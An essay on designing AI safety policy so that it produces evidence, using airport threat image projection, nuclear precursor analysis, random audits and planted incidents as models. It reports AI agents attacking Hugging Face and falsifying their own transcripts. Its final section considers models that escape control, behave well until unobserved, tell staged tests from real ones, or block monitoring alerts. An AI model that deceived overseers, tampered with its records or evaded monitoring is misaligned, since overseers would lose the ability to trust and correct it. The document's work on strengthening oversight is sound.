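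Companies responded quickly. OpenAI announced plans to improve its research security, monitoring, model training and incident response. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found four incidents of its own. Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that Anthropic also temporarily paused some AI training, though the timing alone doesn't show that the attack was the reason. These are promises and early steps, and only an outside test would show whether OpenAI would now notice a similar escape. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) says that OpenAI's account revealed missed warning signs but left open what standards the rest of the industry should follow.

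The law has moved more slowly. California sued OpenAI under statutes older than SB 53, and its governor announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and independent testing. The White House obtained voluntary promises from six companies to hire outside auditors, but other pressures may explain those promises.

It is harder to say whether attention has spread beyond the kind of failure that made the news. Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had reported, which is a good sign. But OpenAI's proposal to California closely fits the last disaster, because it would require monitoring for serious incidents such as break-ins. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were missing from its contractor platforms. That failure injured nobody and fits none of SB 53's four definitions, and a law that added only break-ins would still not cover it. The governor's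 wider recommendations might cover it if they include safeguards that fail without causing harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it leaves out failures that journalists didn't hear about or didn't find interesting. Politicians who learn about AI failures from the same news will miss the same ones.

Katrina had a similar effect. In January 2005, experts called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", without much result. In 2006, the year after Katrina struck two thousand miles away, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including many in Los Angeles who would gain little from it directly. But Healy and Malhotra found no general tendency for disaster damage to increase later spending on preparedness, so it may take a disaster as notorious as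 Katrina to increase it.

Public attention also fades. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By the middle of 2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the drop, but it was probably still large. Hurricane Betsy had led to a federal levee project in 1965. It was due to be finished by 1978 but was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

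### Policies that assume prevention will work

Many researchers expect that only a harmful incident or a near miss will make strict AI rules politically possible. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks waiting for one would be a mistake. AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about how companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals would work together if prevention failed. These groups have no shared vocabulary for such an emergency, have no agreed way to escalate it, and don't know what the others would do.

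The July attack fits this description because at first neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Ten days passed between the attack and OpenAI's announcement.

Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives like those that discourage preparedness for floods. A company that slows its work to plan for emergencies bears the burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments on climate change, groups of players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When nobody knew exactly how much they needed to contribute, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

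As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

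The authority could see at once which companies had not filed a plan. But a company could file an impressive plan that it couldn't carry out, and only a drill would expose that. Mengesha acknowledges this danger and adds that a full registry could give everyone false confidence. Like a levee, the registry would also be politically fragile. If several years passed without an emergency, a legislature looking for savings would see plans that nobody had used.

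## How can a policy against catastrophe be designed to teach us something?

If the authority that ran a registry of emergency plans also held drills, a legislature would have results to review even in years without an emergency. Other policies can also include activities that produce evidence whether or not anyone attacks. Airports, airlines and nuclear regulators have used such methods for decades, long enough to learn their weaknesses.

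### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Airport X-ray screeners hardly ever see a bomb, and people are bad at finding things they hardly ever see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Staff who review flagged AI conversations may well have the same trouble, because nearly all of those conversations are harmless.

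Many airports use *threat image projection*, a kind of planted test. In a planted test, the tester introduces an artificial failure and measures how often a safeguard catches it. At the airport, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the machine put it there. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the picture.

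*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who did well on the planted images were more likely to pass the covert tests, so the images are a reasonable way to tell good screeners from bad ones. But screeners caught a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the planted images. An airport would therefore be too optimistic if it expected to catch the same share of real bombs as of planted images.

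One reason is that some of the pictures look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Scores can also rise because screeners remember the pictures. Average scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the pictures.

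Planted images may also help screeners find real weapons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a rare letter T among many Ls. The students found more Ts when the researchers mixed in extra ones and pointed them out afterwards. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared among the extra ones. A screener who practises on planted guns may therefore get no better at spotting an unfamiliar explosive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting images did not improve detection more than having two people check each scan.

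The tester also has to keep the test secret. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* describes covert tests that contractors ran at 40 airports for the US Transportation Security Administration. Screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests, partly because they had been able to recognise the local testers. An AI company that tested its own monitoring team could easily get misleadingly good results for the same reason.

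### Putting a number on a near miss

Near misses can reveal failures that testers didn't think to plant, but getting people to report near misses is difficult. When a pilot reports a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes the pilot's name before passing the information on. The Federal Aviation Administration also normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days and didn't break the rule deliberately. Accidents and crimes don't qualify, so the protection mainly covers the honest mistakes that regulators need to know about.

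AI companies get much less in return for a report. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that reporting a serious incident under the EU's code of practice is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is weaker than a promise not to punish. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI incident reporting be compulsory for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary for milder ones. They fear that a broad compulsory rule would either discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports. Voluntary reporting would produce more descriptions of near misses, but their number would still depend on who chose to report.

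The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme that estimates how close each such event came to *core damage*, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. This lets it learn from the events without relying on how many there are. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

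The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. After an event at a plant, such as a storm that cuts off its power, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what else was broken at the time. If a part was broken but nothing happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault that raises the probability by at least one in a million counts as a *precursor*.

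A fault at the South Texas nuclear plant shows how the second calculation works. In October 2024, operators tested a pressure relief valve and it didn't open. A loose electrical connection had disabled the manual control for almost three years. The NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025) treats the fault as lasting one year, the longest period its rules allow. The plant's own model put the usual risk of core damage from fires at 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and the risk with this valve out of action at 1.78 times as much. The added risk from fires was therefore

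6.3 × 10⁻⁷ × (1.78 − 1) × 1 year = 4.9 × 10⁻⁷

Hurricanes, equipment failures and other hazards added 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Six other events or faults that overlapped with the broken valve added about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The total was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 400,000, which made the fault a precursor.

The method can also reveal danger even when no one has broken the rules. In August 2020 a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The slides for the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* report that the emergency systems kept working and inspectors found no violations. Yet the NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) estimated the probability of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴ (one in 1,250), about 320 times the figure for the South Texas valve.

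Simply counting precursors would hide such differences. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter found no significant rise in the number of precursors and concluded that the NRC's oversight remained effective. The figures are decent evidence that safety had not deteriorated badly, but they can't show how much the NRC's oversight contributed.

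These numbers are only as accurate as the model that produced them. The NRC's model of South Texas left out fires, so the analysts took the multiplier of 1.78 from the plant's operator. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI incident turns into a catastrophe. A regulator could still rank incidents crudely by how many more safeguards would have had to fail before people got hurt. One incident contained by the last remaining safeguard would deserve more attention than fifty that several remaining safeguards could have stopped.

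### Forty incidents that never happened

The main weakness of AI incident reporting is that a regulator can't tell how many incidents companies have missed or concealed. Planted tests could help. Suppose a law requires AI companies to report near misses, and an outside testing body plants 40 harmless ones over a year. In one, a scripted agent copies a dummy file out of its permitted area. In another, a false log entry indicates that somebody has switched off the monitoring. One or two people at each company help set these up, and the staff who look for incidents know only that some may be planted.

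The companies report 30 of the 40, so the capture rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. They also report 12 real incidents. The estimated number of real incidents is

12 ÷ 0.75 = 16

The two ends of the interval give a range of roughly 14 to 20 real incidents. That range allows for uncertainty about the capture rate, but not for chance in how many real incidents the companies caught. If we allow for both, any number from 12 to about 24 would be unsurprising. The regulator has still learned a lot, because without an estimate of the capture rate, 12 reports could have meant 12 incidents or 200.

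The estimate assumes that planted and real incidents are equally easy to catch. The airport results suggest that planted ones may be easier, in which case the true number of real incidents is higher than the estimate.

| Share of real incidents that companies report | Real incidents implied by 12 reports |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 25% | 48 |

The testing body can improve the estimate by planting incidents of varying difficulty. Suppose 20 of the 40 planted incidents were obvious and 20 were subtle, and companies reported 19 of the obvious ones (95%) and 11 of the subtle ones (55%). If four of the 12 real reports describe obvious incidents and eight describe subtle ones, the estimate rises to about 19 (4 ÷ 0.95 plus 8 ÷ 0.55). But this doesn't help with kinds of incident that nobody has imagined. Companies might miss every one of those, and the measured capture rate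 would still be 75%.

Planting incidents would also make it riskier to conceal one. If there were 40 planted incidents and 16 real ones, a manager who found one and couldn't tell which kind it was would face a 71% chance that the testers already knew about it.

### Inspecting at random

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which is a good way to find violations but a bad way to estimate how common they are. If they follow up 20 tip-offs and find 15 violations, they learn that the tips were good, but not whether violations are common among companies that nobody has complained about.

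A random sample avoids this problem. The US Internal Revenue Service picks most of the returns it audits because they look suspicious, but it also audits some at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Because there are only a few leading AI companies, inspectors would do better to sample the companies' activities than the companies themselves. Suppose inspectors pick 200 training and test runs at random and find that 10 had no working monitoring. The estimated violation rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 9%. That interval would be about the same whether the companies had done ten thousand runs or a million.

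Random selection removes the bias in where inspectors look, but they can still miss problems in the runs they inspect. Tax auditors miss some hidden income even in random audits, so the Internal Revenue Service adjusts its estimates upward. The companies also have to give inspectors a complete list of runs to choose from. Otherwise, inspectors could learn nothing about undeclared runs even with a perfect random sample of the declared ones, as happened with Iraq's undeclared buildings.

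Random inspection can also check the main assumption behind the planted incidents, which is that companies catch real incidents at the same rate. Suppose inspectors read a random sample of the companies' raw records and find ten real incidents, of which the companies had reported four. That suggests a capture rate of 40% for real incidents, compared with 75% for planted ones, and 12 reports would then imply about 30 incidents. Four out of ten is too small a sample for a precise estimate. The true rate may also be lower, because inspectors probably notice the same incidents that companies find easiest to notice.

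### One company at a time

*Staggered adoption* gives a government its best chance to measure a rule's effect. The government introduces the rule to one group after another, ideally in random order, and compares the groups that have it with those still waiting. It can't make this comparison if it introduces the rule everywhere on the same day.

The Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine one area at a time over four years, starting in 1986. The vaccine's main purpose was to prevent liver cancer, which takes decades to develop. But researchers could find out within a few years whether vaccinated children were catching hepatitis B less often, and the virus was known to cause liver cancer. AI policy has no intermediate measure with such a well-established link to catastrophe, but the share of planted incidents that are caught would at least show whether a rule was improving detection.

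Staggering the dates when companies adopt a policy can get useful results from very few companies. Suppose six AI companies adopt a new monitoring standard at three-month intervals, in an order drawn by lot, while testers plant incidents at all six throughout. If each company's capture rate jumps just after it adopts the standard and at no other time, luck is a poor explanation, because only one of the 720 possible orders matches that pattern. If three companies drawn by lot adopted the standard together and were compared with the other three, the probability of getting even the clearest result by luck would be one in 20.

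The results would be less clear if companies began following the standard before their turn. The last company would also start 15 months after the first, which is hard to defend if the standard is clearly valuable and every company could start at once. The delay is easier to defend when there are too few qualified auditors for that, because some companies must wait anyway and a lottery is a fair way to decide which.

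### Saying in advance what would count as failure

A policy's supporters and opponents can explain away almost any result that counts against their view. This is harder if lawmakers say beforehand what result would count as failure and when they will look for it.

Suppose lawmakers expect companies to catch 75% of incidents under a reporting law. They announce that the law will fail its first review if companies report fewer than 25 of 40 planted incidents. If companies really catch 75%, the law has about a 3% chance of failing the review. If they catch only 50%, it has a 92% chance. A failed review would have a likelihood ratio of about 35, which is strong evidence that the system catches too little. Ten years without a catastrophe gave a ratio of only 1.1 in the other direction, so a review should rely on test results like these.

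American guidance on medical devices that use AI is a partial precedent. As Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco describe it in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), a company specifies in advance how it will modify a device and how it will check that each change works. The article also calls for every major framework for evaluating AI to have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it is supposed to. AI companies' safety frameworks would be more useful if they specified what result would show that the company's safeguards weren't working.

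Somebody also has to act on the result. Zenko reports that TSA headquarters neither required local security directors to follow the recommendations from covert tests nor tracked whether they did. Defense Daily reports that the agency's inspectors had formally submitted nine weaknesses since 2015, and that the agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. A declared criterion should therefore name who must respond to a failure and by what date.

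### Records, and someone independent to read them

An investigator can't reconstruct a failure if nobody kept the evidence. How long companies should keep it depends on how long failures go unnoticed. Anthropic's missing filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Companies should also store copies where their AI agents can't alter them, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts. Keeping records for a long time creates a security risk, because a store of private conversations is a target for theft. A company could reduce that risk by keeping full records of its own tests and training for years, but deleting customers' conversations sooner.

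The United States has a permanent body for investigating transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that Congress charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, finding the probable cause and recommending changes. The board doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator without criticising itself. It also doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, whereas METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only on terms it had agreed with OpenAI.

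A similar board for AI, like the transport board, would be able to recommend changes but not order them. It would also have fewer accidents to learn from than aviation investigators do, so it would have to spend most of its time on near misses, which it would hear about only if companies detected and reported them.

### What happens once the results matter

Gasser and colleagues argue that people start to game any measure once something depends on it. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that recognised when its diesel cars were being tested for emissions and cut their pollution only during the test. Gasser and colleagues think AI makes the problem worse because benchmark results can feed straight into training. A model may then adapt to a test without anyone deciding to cheat.

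They consider this decay inevitable, which seems too strong for tests that closely resemble the real task. A screener who learns to find every well-hidden dummy bomb has mostly learned to find bombs. But the decay is a serious problem for any test that companies can practise for. If they know what last year's planted incidents looked like, they can build a detector for exactly those.

The best protection is a second measure that the companies can't prepare for. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. Similarly, testers could plant some incidents of familiar kinds and some of completely new ones. If the capture rate rose from 75% to 95% for the familiar kinds but stayed at 60% for the new ones, most of the improvement would come from practice. Gasser and colleagues make a related point about the Hubble Space Telescope, which went into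 orbit with a misshapen mirror. The instruments used to check it were faulty, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

### Tests that real attackers would not recognise

Testers may also choose the wrong attack. The undercover team that got past American screeners almost every time in 2015 hid the items on their bodies, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Screeners could have scored perfectly on planted X-ray images and still missed every item hidden this way. An AI company could likewise catch nearly every misbehaving agent and have no defence against a dishonest employee.

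This is a good reason to distrust a pass, but a much weaker one to dismiss a failure. Zenko quotes the department's inspector general, John Roth, telling Congress that the undercover team had no specialised training. If untrained auditors could get through that often, skilled terrorists probably could too. Testers can make a pass more informative by taking methods from real incidents and using several teams that don't share their ideas.

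### Helping the attackers

Criminals can learn where to strike from a published failure. The TSA keeps secret the score its screeners must reach on planted images, and Roth told a Senate committee that the results of his latest covert tests were classified.

Secrecy also protects officials who haven't fixed anything. People inside the TSA knew about the nine weaknesses it had left unresolved, but that was not enough to get them fixed. A regulator can publish the number of tests, the share that failed and how many weaknesses remain open after a deadline, while keeping the methods secret. An attacker learns little from hearing that companies missed 10 of 40 planted incidents. Similarly, the NRC already publishes a yearly summary of its security inspections at nuclear sites, including exercises in which mock attackers try to defeat a plant's guards. If the failure rate were high enough to encourage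 an attack, the regulator could tell legislators first and the public after the repairs. It should set the publication date in advance, though, or the repairs might never be finished.

### When the last test is the real one

Some AI safety researchers doubt that any of this would help with the most dangerous systems. People can learn from failures only while AI systems are too weak to do irreparable damage, but the safeguards have to work on systems that can. Much could change between those two stages. For instance, models might write their own successors, or understand the company's monitoring better than its staff do. A model that wanted to escape human control might also behave well until it had a real chance, and it could probably tell a real chance from a staged one.

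Suppose a safeguard faces four important, unanticipated changes and has a 90% chance of surviving each. It has only a 66% chance of surviving all four (0.9⁴), however well it did in earlier tests. With three such safeguards, the chance that at least one survives is 96% if they fail independently, but still 66% if they share the same weaknesses. Separately written programs have tended to fail on the same inputs, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

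Other researchers reply that AI has mostly improved gradually, so many of these changes should appear one at a time, in systems weak enough to study. Crash tests are informative because the cars tested are nearly the same as the cars on the road. Similarly, lessons from one generation of models should carry over reasonably well to the next if the two are closely alike and the models aren't trying to deceive anyone. The second condition matters more, because if a model is hiding its intentions, people see only the failures it doesn't hide, and a long series of good results may be very weak evidence of safety.

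Lessons about people and organisations are more likely to carry over to stronger models. A planted incident can show whether an alert at three in the morning reaches someone with the authority to shut a system down, and whether that person does it. A company that fails this test with today's models would probably fail with stronger ones. Passing shows that its staff respond when an alert arrives, but a more capable model might be able to stop the alert from being sent.
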